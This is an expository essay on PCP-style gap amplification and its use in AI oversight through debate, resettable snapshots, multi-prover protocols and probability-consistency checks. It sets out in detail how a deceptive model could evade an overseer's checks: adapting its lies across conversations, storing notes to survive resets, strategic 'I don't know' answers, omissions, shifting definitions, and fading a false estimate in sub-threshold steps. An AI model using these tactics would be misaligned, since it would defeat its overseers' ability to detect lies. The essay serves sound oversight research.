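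A round begins with *preprocessing*, which gives every point the same small number of links. Germany has nine borders, so the prover must colour nine copies of Germany, one for each border. Links between the copies require them all to be the same colour, and these links form a graph with good expansion. If the prover repairs a few borders by giving some copies a different colour, a proportionate number of the links between copies break. Dinur then adds links across the whole map to give it good expansion too. The rules on these links allow any answers, so they never break, but the next step uses the links as routes. Each point also gets a link to itself. The extra links reduce the share of broken rules by a constant factor.

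*Powering* is the step that spreads the error. Next to each country, the prover must now list the colours of every country within *t*/2 steps. The new graph has a link for every path of *t* steps, and the lists at the two ends of a link must match the same colouring, one that breaks no rule in the area the two lists cover.

If we ignore the copies and extra links and set *t* to 4, Spain's list covers every country within two borders, including Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Nobody can colour those four correctly, so every check that uses Spain's list now fails, even though the colours on both sides of Spain's own borders were fine.

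Most contradictions are more spread out. In a ring of 1,001 countries, for example, two colours can alternate along any short stretch but not all the way round. Every list can therefore be correct by itself, and the prover can try to hide the problem by giving the same country different colours on different lists.

Dinur gives each country its most popular colour, the one that appears most often for it on lists about *t*/2 random steps away. These colours form an ordinary colouring of the map, so they break at least the original share of rules. Suppose a path crosses a link whose rule is broken. If the lists at the path's two ends give the popular colours for the two countries the link joins, the check on that path fails. Dinur can guarantee a fixed chance that the lists give those colours only for about 2√*t* steps in the middle of the path. The links from each country to itself help, because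 they make slightly shorter and slightly longer walks end in much the same places. Powering therefore multiplies the unsat value by at least a constant times √*t*, as long as that value was no higher than 1/*t* before.

This works only if the crossings are spread over many paths. A random walk on a ring keeps retracing its steps, so 100 steps cover only about 15 different links. On a random graph with ten links per point, they cover nearly 90. If both graphs had the same number of links, a path would cross a given broken link equally often on average, but on the ring a few paths would cross it again and again while most never reached it. If *N* is the number of counted crossings on a random path, Dinur uses the inequality

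Pr[*N* > 0] ≥ E[*N*]² / E[*N*²],

where E stands for the average. Good expansion prevents repeated crossings from making E[*N*²] much larger than E[*N*], so the chance of at least one crossing stays close to the average number.

After powering, each entry in the proof is a long list instead of one of three colours, so reading two entries means reading many more bits. Further rounds would make the lists longer until each one contained the whole map. The round therefore ends with *alphabet reduction*, which replaces each check on two lists with many small checks on a few bits. The prover writes both lists in an error-correcting code and adds an encoded proof that they pass the original check. This added proof can be exponentially longer than the lists, as it would be with the Hadamard code, but its length still doesn't depend on the size of the map because the length of the lists doesn't.

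Because of the code, an encoded pair of lists that fails the original check differs in many bits from every encoded pair that passes, so a constant fraction of the small checks must fail. All the small proofs about France's list must also use the same encoded copy of it, or the prover could show each check a different version. Alphabet reduction lowers the unsat value by another constant factor, and powering has to raise it by enough to outweigh that loss.

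### From one in a thousand to one in thirty-two

To keep the numbers small, suppose that preprocessing divides the unsat value by four, powering multiplies it by 16, and alphabet reduction halves it. The bad border starts as one broken rule in 1,000. That fraction falls to one in 4,000 after preprocessing, rises to four in 1,000 after powering, and ends the round at two in 1,000. With these factors, the guaranteed fraction stops growing at 1/32, which it reaches after five rounds.

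A verifier who checked random borders on the original map would need 4,603 checks for a 99% chance of finding the bad one, and would do better to check all 1,000 in turn. After five rounds, 146 random checks are enough. If the map had a billion borders, one of them bad, 25 rounds would reduce the number of checks to the same 146.

The price is the length of the proof. Each round multiplies the size of the graph by some constant *C*, so log₂ *m* rounds on a graph with *m* links multiply it by

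*C*^(log₂ *m*) = *m*^(log₂ *C*).

That is a fixed power of *m*, as the theorem requires, but the power can be enormous. If powering multiplied the unsat value by exactly √*t*, a gain of 16 would need paths of 256 steps. With ten links per point, each round would multiply the number of links by 10^255, and the final proof would be at least about *m*^850 long. On a map with 1,000 borders, 128 steps would normally reach every country, so each list would contain the entire colouring and the verifier would save nothing.

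Dinur also found a way to make the proofs much shorter. Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan had already built a compact format in which a false claim breaks at least a 1/(log *n*)^*c* fraction of the rules, for some constant *c*. Starting from that format, Dinur's method needs only about log log *n* rounds, and the final proof is longer than the original by a factor of some power of log *n*. The constants are still impractical, and *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) describes the ones in the published analysis as "galactic".

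### Shorter proofs from high-dimensional expanders

Powering has another limit. Andrej Bogdanov proved in 2005 that if the verifier reads only two entries, Dinur's method can't bring the chance of accepting a false claim below about one half. Repeating the check lowers that chance, but the verifier has to read more entries. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) constructs proofs that make the chance as small as desired while the verifier still reads only two entries. These proofs have length *n*(log *n*)^*C*, where *C* depends on how small the chance has to be.

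One consistency test resembles comparing overlapping witness statements. The prover writes a list of answers for each of many groups of *k* questions. The verifier picks two groups that share about √*k* questions and checks that their lists agree on the shared questions. If the lists pass even a small share of these tests, a noticeable share of them must nearly match one common set of answers. But with 1,000 questions there are about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten, far too many to write down.

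A *high-dimensional expander* provides a much smaller collection of groups on which the test still works. *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* (2026) describes it as a graph with few links but many overlapping *cliques*, which are groups of points that all link to each other. Ordinary expansion concerns how many links leave a group. In a high-dimensional expander, the overlaps between cliques must also be well spread, so a prover who answers one way on some cliques and another way on the rest creates many disagreements where they overlap.

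The rules the verifier has to check usually don't follow the links of such a graph. Bafna and colleagues solved this by treating the graph as a communication network, where each answer travels from point to point until it reaches the answer it has to be compared with. A cheating prover can corrupt some of the links, so the researchers designed routes on which corrupting a small share of them blocks or alters only a proportionate share of the messages. This approach can replace Dinur's last rounds, raising the share of broken rules from one in a power of log *n* to a constant.

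Until recently, the only known graphs with all the required properties relied on deep number theory. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (Hopkins and Ray, 2026) gives a much simpler construction, which also yields a simple probabilistically checkable proof of nearly linear length. Each point in the new graphs has more links than in the best earlier ones, but the number still grows more slowly than any power of the graph's size.

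The shortest proofs so far date from November 2026, when Gay and Jeronimo described a method they call "code-to-PCP holography". For a computation made of simple gates joined by wires, with *n* gates and wires in total, the proof's length in bits is proportional to *n* log *n*. The logarithm comes entirely from checking that the wires run to the right places. Nobody knows whether a length proportional to *n* is possible.

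In their method, the verifier needs to know that a certain expression equals zero at every gate. If it is nonzero at only one gate in a million, random sampling will almost certainly miss the error, even if every string in the proof is a perfect codeword. The prover therefore has to supply extra strings, related to the original ones by algebraic equations. If the equations hold, the values at the gates across all these strings must form a codeword of a code with constant distance. Any nonzero codeword of such a code is nonzero in a constant fraction of places, so a single error forces many others. If the equations don't hold, they fail in a constant fraction of places, and sampling finds those failures instead.

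### Could these theorems make an AI tell the truth?

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, it wanted to know whether results like this could help with debate. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave at a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, Aaronson describes the question as how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell it the truth. Besides the PCP theorem, the team had in mind IP = PSPACE, which concerns a verifier who questions one prover, and MIP = NEXP, which concerns several provers who can't confer.

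Aaronson points out that all these theorems need a mathematical statement of the claim, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as mathematics. "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?" he asks. He still hopes the theorems will lead to something useful. UK AISI is also looking for progress on formalisation. It suspects that formalising some intuitive ideas in AI security would make hard problems approachable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory.

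The table sets out how much of the theory applies when an overseer questions a model in ordinary language.

| In an encoded proof | With ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| The verifier doesn't need to know the answer in advance | Still true, if a false answer would break a relation the overseer can check |
| Extra computing power doesn't help a prover defend a false claim | True only if no consistent set of answers supports the lie |
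| One error in the original argument forces errors throughout the proof | Not true in general, since the lie may affect only a few related answers |
| Both sides start from a formal statement of the claim | Possible for mathematics and some claims about software |
| An honest prover can write out the whole proof | Often impossible, and costly where it is possible |
| The prover fixes the proof before the verifier chooses where to read | Not guaranteed, since a model writes each answer when somebody asks for it |

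When a claim has a formal statement, a computer can often check an ordinary proof of it in full, so an overseer may not need a probabilistically checkable one. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Lean has certified the proof, although hardly any human had understood it when Aaronson discussed it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Reading only a few bits would help mainly with records too long to check in full, such as the record of a large program's long run.

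Amplification also works only on contradictions, and some lies contradict nothing. Suppose three colours are enough for some map, and the prover has a correct colouring where Belgium is green. The prover could swap red and green everywhere and say that Belgium is red. This is a lie about the colouring the prover had, but it breaks no rule, so the unsat value would stay at zero after any number of rounds. In the software example, the code determines what happens in the run, so a false account of the run has to contradict the code somewhere. But if the overseer asks why the model wrote the code that way, a false answer may not have to contradict anything.

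Any contradiction spreads because the verifier requires each answer to include a list of answers to every question within 128 steps. Nobody answering "Does this function send user data?" would naturally add such a list. An overseer could imitate powering by asking for overlapping reports, each covering one function and all the functions it calls. A lie about one function would then have to appear in every report that covered it. This might catch a model that loses track of what it has written, but a careful model could repeat the same lie in each report. That strategy fails in Dinur's construction because the lists must also satisfy the rules of the map, and if the claim is false, they must violate some of those rules.

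An encoded proof wouldn't improve the bound from training much either, because a false proof on a rare topic would barely lower the average score even if it failed every check. It would help an overseer who wants to verify one important answer before acting on it, because a few checks would be enough however long the underlying argument was.

Even an honest model would need a complete ordinary proof before it could encode anything. It might have good reason to believe that a chemical plant is safe to restart without being able to derive this step by step. The encoding would also amplify honest mistakes. If the model got one step wrong in a million-step record and then encoded it, the verifier could reject a true claim as readily as a false one. A few wrong bits in the encoded proof would do less harm, since the verifier would probably read other bits. Ordinary software could record a program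 run and encode the record without such mistakes, but a judgment about a chemical plant may not come with any record to encode.

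## Holding a model to the same answers across separate questionings

A written proof stays the same while a verifier reads it, but a model writes each answer after seeing the question and everything that came before it. This lets the model lie without telling most of the cover lies counted so far. In the software example, a model that denies sending user data also has to deny either that the function reads the data into a buffer or that it sends the buffer's contents to an outside server. The model can choose again in each conversation, admitting whichever part the overseer asks about first.

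| Question | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function send user data to an outside server? | No (false) | No (false) |
| Does it read user data into the buffer? | Yes (true) | No (false) |
| Does it pass the buffer's contents to a network call to an outside server? | No (false) | Yes (true) |

Neither conversation fails a consistency check on its own. The two true answers together imply that the function sends user data, but an overseer who checks each conversation separately will never combine them.

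The Hadamard code shows how many fewer false answers a liar needs this way. With ten functions and 1,024 lists, any consistent false story made half the answers false. Suppose instead that the overseer asks all three questions of each test in one conversation, and the model wants to lie only about the list that contains just function 2. Whenever that list comes up, the model can falsify one other answer in the same test to make the equation hold. It then passes every test with only about 0.2% of its answers false. With 20 functions, the share is about two in a million, far below an ε of 0.1%.

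### Fresh copies and restored snapshots

The simplest remedy is to ask each question in a new conversation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) suggests questioning separate copies of a language model that can't communicate, or one model with the earlier messages removed. A copy that sees only the question about the buffer has no access to what another copy has admitted. The copies can still share a false story, because they are the same model, but they have to stick to it whatever else the overseer asks, so the model again needs its full set of cover lies.

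Some questions make sense only after a long piece of work, such as a question about one line of a report the model has just drafted. A fresh copy of the model might draft a different report. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, propose saving a snapshot of the model once it has finished the work. The overseer asks one question, restores the snapshot, and asks the next. Each answer can depend on the work but not on the other questions, so the overseer can treat the work as a written proof without receiving all of it.

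The method fails if the model can store information anywhere that the overseer doesn't reset. For example, an AI agent that keeps notes in a file could record what it has already denied. Buhl and colleagues add that a system might interfere with the resetting itself.

Another approach is to make the model commit to its answers before it knows which ones the overseer will check. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the prover first sends a *checksum*, a short string calculated from a long list of answers, and must later prove that the answers it relies on match the checksum. Without this step, the prover could justify each later answer with a slightly different version of the earlier ones.

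### Cross-examination in debate

Debate uses the same idea when one debater questions an earlier copy of the other. Barnes and Christiano, who introduced this kind of cross-examination in 2020, wanted to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. In one example, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both subclaims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then they count 5 twice.

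The honest debater can ask a separate copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second subclaim is false. If it answers yes, the subclaims don't imply the conclusion. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination also reduces the judge's work. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a supposed mistake. The judge checks only that step, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that, when the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates, the judge has to read at most log₂ of the number of gates, plus three bits. For a million gates that is about 23 bits, most of which give the location of the mistake. The judge still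 depends on the second debater to find the mistake, which may be impossible if the argument is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano also worried that the game used in training might have no equilibrium, because a debater under cross-examination has an incentive to be unpredictable to the opponent's copies but give the same answers as its own copies. The lack of an equilibrium would be a serious problem for the argument from consistency, because the bound on the average error rate applies only at or near one.

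### Why separated provers can prove more

Complexity theorists study the same separation in *multi-prover interactive proofs*, which Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988. The verifier questions several provers, who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start, like suspects whom police interview in separate rooms.

Suppose the provers claim that three colours are enough for a map with 2^100 countries, where a short computer program determines which countries share a border. Nobody could write out the whole colouring. A verifier who asks a single prover about two neighbours learns nothing, because the prover can name any colour for the first country and a different one for the second. But if the verifier asks one prover about Belgium and another about France, neither knows which border is being checked, so each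 needs a colour ready for every country. The verifier sometimes asks both about the same country, so their colourings also have to match.

The provers' strategies then act as a written proof with 2^100 entries. The verifier still needs an encoding like those behind the PCP theorem so that a few random checks will expose a single bad border.

Separated provers can therefore convince a verifier of harder claims than a single prover can. With one prover, a verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though perhaps over a very long time. A computer can find that prover's best strategy by trying every possible conversation in turn and keeping only one in memory at a time. This search doesn't work for separated provers, because their answers have to match across different conversations. With separated provers, the verifier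 can check every problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Cross-examination also expands what debate can check from PSPACE to NEXP.

Holden and Kalai (2019), in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE*, describe a classic way to catch provers who adapt their answers. The verifier asks one prover all the questions and another prover only one of them, chosen at random, then compares their answers to that question. Suppose one copy of a model falsifies an extra answer to pass a three-question test in the Hadamard code, but another copy answers that question truthfully when asked it alone. The comparison exposes the difference with probability at least one third, so 12 independent attempts would expose it more than 99% of the time.

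Guan and colleagues prove that a single model the overseer can reset can replace any number of separated provers without making a false claim more likely to pass. Their conversion from a resettable prover to two separated ones is much less reliable. If a verifier puts ten questions to a resettable prover and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, the matching protocol with two separated provers might accept one up to 93% of the time when run only once.

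These results don't carry over automatically to questions that need human judgment. The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP can fail when a computation consults a *black box*, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't inspect. Guan and colleagues therefore consider only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the black box's answers change. A majority vote with a clear winner is robust, but a conclusion that depends on every step isn't. Chen and colleagues also study robust computations, but they drop this requirement when the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

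Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on majority votes by a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. In the largest test, computing the result directly would have taken about 67 million guesses, but the verifier needed about 80. After a one-time setup, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. These tests measure how much computation the protocol needs, but they don't show how a lying language model would respond, because the prover was an ordinary program.

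### Answers that look independent

Provers can appear independent even when their answers depend on each other's questions. Suppose two provers claim that two colours are enough to colour a map of Belgium, France and Luxembourg, which all border each other. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one country. The provers always name the same colour for the same country and different colours for different countries, but each says "red" half the time, whichever country the verifier asks the other about.

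Every check passes, although no such colouring exists. If each prover had a fixed colour for each country, at least one possible check would fail. But neither prover's answers alone reveal what the verifier asked the other. This is a *non-signalling strategy*, meaning that the probabilities of the answers from any group of provers depend only on the questions that group received. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) points out that provers can't carry out some of these strategies without communicating.

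Allowing such strategies removes much of the benefit of having several provers. With two non-signalling provers, a verifier can check only the problems in PSPACE, the same as with one. If the number of provers grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, the verifier can check the problems in EXP, which are solvable in exponential time. Researchers believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP. Holden and Kalai proved that, for a problem of size *n*, using up to about the square root of log *n* non-signalling provers doesn't get beyond PSPACE if the verifier must almost never accept a false claim.

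An overseer who finds that a model says yes to a question equally often, whatever else is in the conversation, therefore can't conclude that the model's answers are fixed. The two provers in the colouring example would pass that test. The overseer has to prevent the model from seeing the questions together.

Cryptography can substitute for separate provers when one machine has to receive all the questions. The verifier encrypts each question separately, and the prover computes its answers without decrypting the questions. Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum showed that this works if the original multi-prover proof is secure against non-signalling provers. But running a large language model on encrypted text would be extremely slow.

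### Words that change meaning between subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed for dealing with obfuscated arguments, has no cross-examination and doesn't penalise inconsistent claims at the same level of an argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in their safety case that a debater could therefore define the same term differently in different subclaims to make an invalid argument look valid. The human judge sees only the claims at the end of the debate and might not notice.

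In the primes example, the opponent could reasonably give both subclaims a high probability, since each is true if "between" includes the endpoints. The debate might then continue with only one subclaim, and a judge who saw it would agree. UK AISI has asked whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help restore cross-examination.

In 2025, Irving proposed a protocol that uses snapshots to address a different problem, that human judges make mistakes and nobody can tell where. Suppose the judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace the judges' answers on any set of questions up to that share. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the judges being right about any particular small set of questions.

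Bob has to choose in advance which answers to reject, or he could reject whichever ones hurt him. But a list covering every possible question would be too long to write down. Irving solves this by saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, someone asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him. Alice and Bob continue from the same saved state, so they can predict what Cliff will do.

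The overseer also asks Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. If ε is 0.1%, he should reject at most about ten out of 10,000. Without the resets, Cliff could accept nearly everything in the sample and then reject every answer that Bob needed to change.

Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate begins. Irving suggested building up Cliff's decisions during the debate instead, but didn't know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions.

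### Answers that commit to nothing

Fresh copies and snapshots are useful only if the model gives definite answers. The lie about the software function needed five more false answers to support it. If the model can answer "I don't know", it can tell that one lie and give this answer to the other five questions without breaking any relation. A false "I don't know" is still a lie, but a judge can rarely mark it wrong without knowing what the model knows.

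Scoring can discourage a liar from avoiding questions by saying "I don't know", but it can also encourage an honest model to guess. Suppose a true answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a false answer loses nine. An honest model should then answer only if it is more than 90% sure, and a liar that says "I don't know" scores one point less than if it told the truth. If the overseer instead deducts four points for "I don't know", the liar scores five points less. But an honest model now scores better on average by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. At 60% confidence, guessing loses three points on average and "I don't know" loses four, so the model should guess even though it will be wrong 40% of the time.

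A narrower rule would penalise claimed ignorance only when the model's other answers settle the question. If one copy admits both parts of the software claim and another says it doesn't know whether the function sends user data, the overseer can penalise the combination. This avoids penalising most honest uncertainty, but it still penalises a model that knows both facts and hasn't connected them.

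The overseer could score an outright refusal the same way as "I don't know", or decline to act until the model answers. But some refusals are legitimate. Prover-estimator debate returns no answer when a conclusion is too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, an outcome Buhl and colleagues regard as safe but less useful. Penalising those cases would encourage answers that the debate can't support. UK AISI is looking for a definition of honesty that would let a debate return the model's real best guess when certainty is impossible.

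Vague answers are harder to classify. A model might say that the function "handles contacts in line with normal practice", which is compatible with sending them anywhere. The overseer could treat an answer as a refusal if a reader can't tell whether it means yes or no. Barnes and Christiano suggested a similar rule for debate, under which a debater who avoids saying whether a claim is true can't rely on it later. But some honest answers are vague because the question is. Whether a virus is alive depends on what "alive" means. The overseer could accept "it depends" without a penalty if the model lists the possible meanings and answers the question for each.

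Stating definitions in the question would make it harder to change them later. The overseer could then penalise copies that give different answers under the same definition. But this may not be enough. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, one question involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, and a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone at one point and the ice plus the air at another. Even simple-looking phrases had several reasonable meanings, and explaining them all took more text than the judge could read. Two honest copies might also disagree about a case that the definition doesn't cover, and would be penalised for it.

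Omission is the hardest to penalise, because leaving out a fact does not make a model's answers inconsistent. A model asked to describe the code could truthfully say that the function reads and encrypts the user's contacts, but not mention that it then sends them to an outside server. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a single human adviser argued for an answer to a judge, and many of the judge's mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that a research paper with true but subtly misleading claims might pass their checks.

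The overseer can turn some omissions into lies by asking whether the function does anything else that would affect the decision to install it. If the model has left something out and says no, it has given a false answer that somebody might be able to grade. The overseer could also reward a second model for finding an omitted fact that changes the judge's decision, and deduct the same amount from the first. Either way, an honest model could lose points for omitting a fact whose importance it didn't recognise. It would have a reason to mention everything that might matter, and the judge could miss the important fact in a very long answer.

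## Checking probabilities, and how a lie can fade out by small steps

A model that isn't sure of an answer can give a probability instead of saying "I don't know", so the overseer still has something definite to compare with other answers. But unlike a yes or a no, a probability can break a relation between answers by only a little. Honest estimates are rarely exact, so the overseer has to let small violations pass. A liar can therefore move from a true estimate to a false one in steps too small to notice.

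### Betting against inconsistent estimates

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if every probability in it follows from a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a 51% chance to both a claim and its negation. If they treat these as fair prices, they will pay $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. They spend $1.02 and get back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome is called a *Dutch book*.

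The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that is sure to win. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes betting a complete test. If a model's estimates pass, no other test of the same estimates can show that they are incoherent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a Dutch book in one model's forecasts for a stock. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who bought a third of a unit of each single-range bet and sold the same amount of the combined bet would make about 0.011 whatever the stock did.

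Philosophers still dispute whether such arguments show that incoherent beliefs are irrational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without settling that dispute, an overseer can use the guaranteed profit to measure how badly a set of answers violates a relation.

### Ten checks on language-model forecasters

Forecasts are a natural place to try consistency checks, because nobody can look up the answer until the event happens. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and on 1,000 of the questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the events happened after the tested models' training data ended.

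GPT-4o then wrote related questions. For example, given one question about whether the United States would pass a certain AI law and another about whether Canada would adopt a national AI policy, it wrote a third about whether both would happen. To avoid absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a language model scored how sensible it was to combine each pair, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs. Another model call rejected questions that didn't have the intended relation. Each forecaster then answered every question separately.

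Paleka and colleagues treated each estimate as a price in a betting market and scored the answers by the largest profit a trader could guarantee. A trader whose trades move the price of a claim from *a* to *p* earns log *p* − log *a* if the claim is true and log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *a*) if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives the estimates *a* and *b* for two questions that mean the same thing, and a trader moves both prices to *p*. The trader's profit is

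2 log *p* − log *a* − log *b* if the claim is true, and

2 log(1 − *p*) − log(1 − *a*) − log(1 − *b*) if it is false.

Raising *p* increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal, which happens when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = √(*ab*) / √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Putting this value of *p* into either line gives the score:

*V*(*a*, *b*) = −2 log(√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))).

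If the two estimates are equal, the sum in the brackets is 1 and the score is zero. If they are 0.7 and 0.4, the trader moves both to about 0.555 and makes at least 0.095. For a claim and its negation, *b* becomes 1 − *b*. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the score was at least 0.01, which is about the score for giving a claim 50% and its negation 60%. Those estimates total ten points more than 100%. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty, and estimates of 89% and 1% score about 0.057.

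The table lists the ten checks, with results for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The last column shows how closely violation scores tracked forecasting error across all the forecasters. Forecasting error is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions from news articles.

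| Check | What coherent estimates must satisfy | How often o1-mini broke it | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two versions of A are equal | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And–or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
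| And | "A and B" is no likelier than either, and at least A plus B minus 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
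| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for the first set of questions and 0.49 for the second. Some of this is because stronger models do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38, which isn't much lower.

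Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues repeatedly replaced GPT-4o-mini's estimates with the prices a trader would set after comparing each claim with its negation. On the news questions, four rounds reduced negation violations from 43% to 9%, but violations of the "and" rule rose from 20% to 65% and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. A forecaster could also pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

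### What newer models do

These scores are now two years old. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) ran the same ten checks on a small model before and after training it on about 52,000 forecasting questions. The training rewarded accuracy and well-judged confidence. After training, the average violation score was 15% lower. The score fell by 75% on the "and" check but rose by 46% on the negation check.

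*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) compared models' direct probability estimates with estimates calculated from their answers to related questions. For example, the chance that a factory will close should equal the average of its chance of closing if a certain newspaper is careful and its chance of closing if the newspaper is careless, weighted by how likely each case is. The two estimates differed by less than two percentage points on average for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In all seven models tested, answers with larger gaps between the estimates tended to be further from the truth. Which estimate was worse depended on the model, so a gap didn't show which one to trust.

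Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 14 related questions about each stock. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, and more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. A liar who saw the questions together could presumably make its estimates consistent too, which is another reason to ask them separately.

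In all of this work, incoherence is correlated with honest error. None of the models had a reason to lie, so the correlations don't show that a capable liar would be incoherent.

### Fading from 70% to 30%

Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to a chemical plant leaking within a month of restarting, but reports 30%. The overseer has records showing that 70% of plants in the same condition leaked, so the model can't misreport that figure. If the overseer knows that the two estimates should match and compares them directly, the score is about 0.17, far above the threshold of 0.01.

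But suppose the overseer only compares neighbouring questions in a chain of 21, which starts with the question about the records and ends with the one about this plant. Each question means almost the same as the next. For example, "leak" becomes "release of gas" and "a month" becomes "30 days". If the answers had to be yes or no, the model would have to switch from one to the other somewhere, and the comparison at that point would show the inconsistency. With probabilities, it can lower its estimate by 0.02 at each step. The 20 comparisons then add up to a score of only about 0.0085.

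| Steps from 0.7 to 0.3 | Size of each step | Highest score for one step | Total score | Violations at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 0 |

The total falls because the score for a small gap depends on the square of the gap. When *a* and *b* are close, and *m* is the point halfway between them,

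*V*(*a*, *b*) ≈ (*a* − *b*)² / (4*m*(1 − *m*)).

Halving the size of each step cuts its score to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total falls by about half. In market terms, a trader facing a smaller gap earns less on each bet and can place fewer bets before the gap closes.

Geometrically, the point (√*a*, √(1 − *a*)) for any probability *a* lies on a quarter circle of radius 1, because the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the cosine of the angle between the points for *a* and *b*. The cosine of a small angle is very close to 1, so the score is close to 0. A score of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 5.7 degrees. The whole range from 0% to 100% covers 90 degrees, so 16 steps can go from certainty that a claim is true to certainty that it is false without a violation.

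The overseer could lower the threshold, but would then flag honest models too. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the most coherent of three sets of estimates still deviated by 0.064 on claims and their negations, three times the size of a 0.02 step. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes items where an estimate should move steadily in one direction as some factor increases. Recent models got the order wrong on about 28% to 33% of them.

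Paleka and colleagues also compared each gap with the random error expected from a forecaster that simulates the event many times. That score is roughly proportional to the gap, so fading the lie out hardly changes the total, which is about 0.62 for one step and 0.58 for 20. But this helps only partly, because each small step is still far below the measure's threshold, and an overseer who adds up the steps also adds up honest errors.

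### What fading costs the liar

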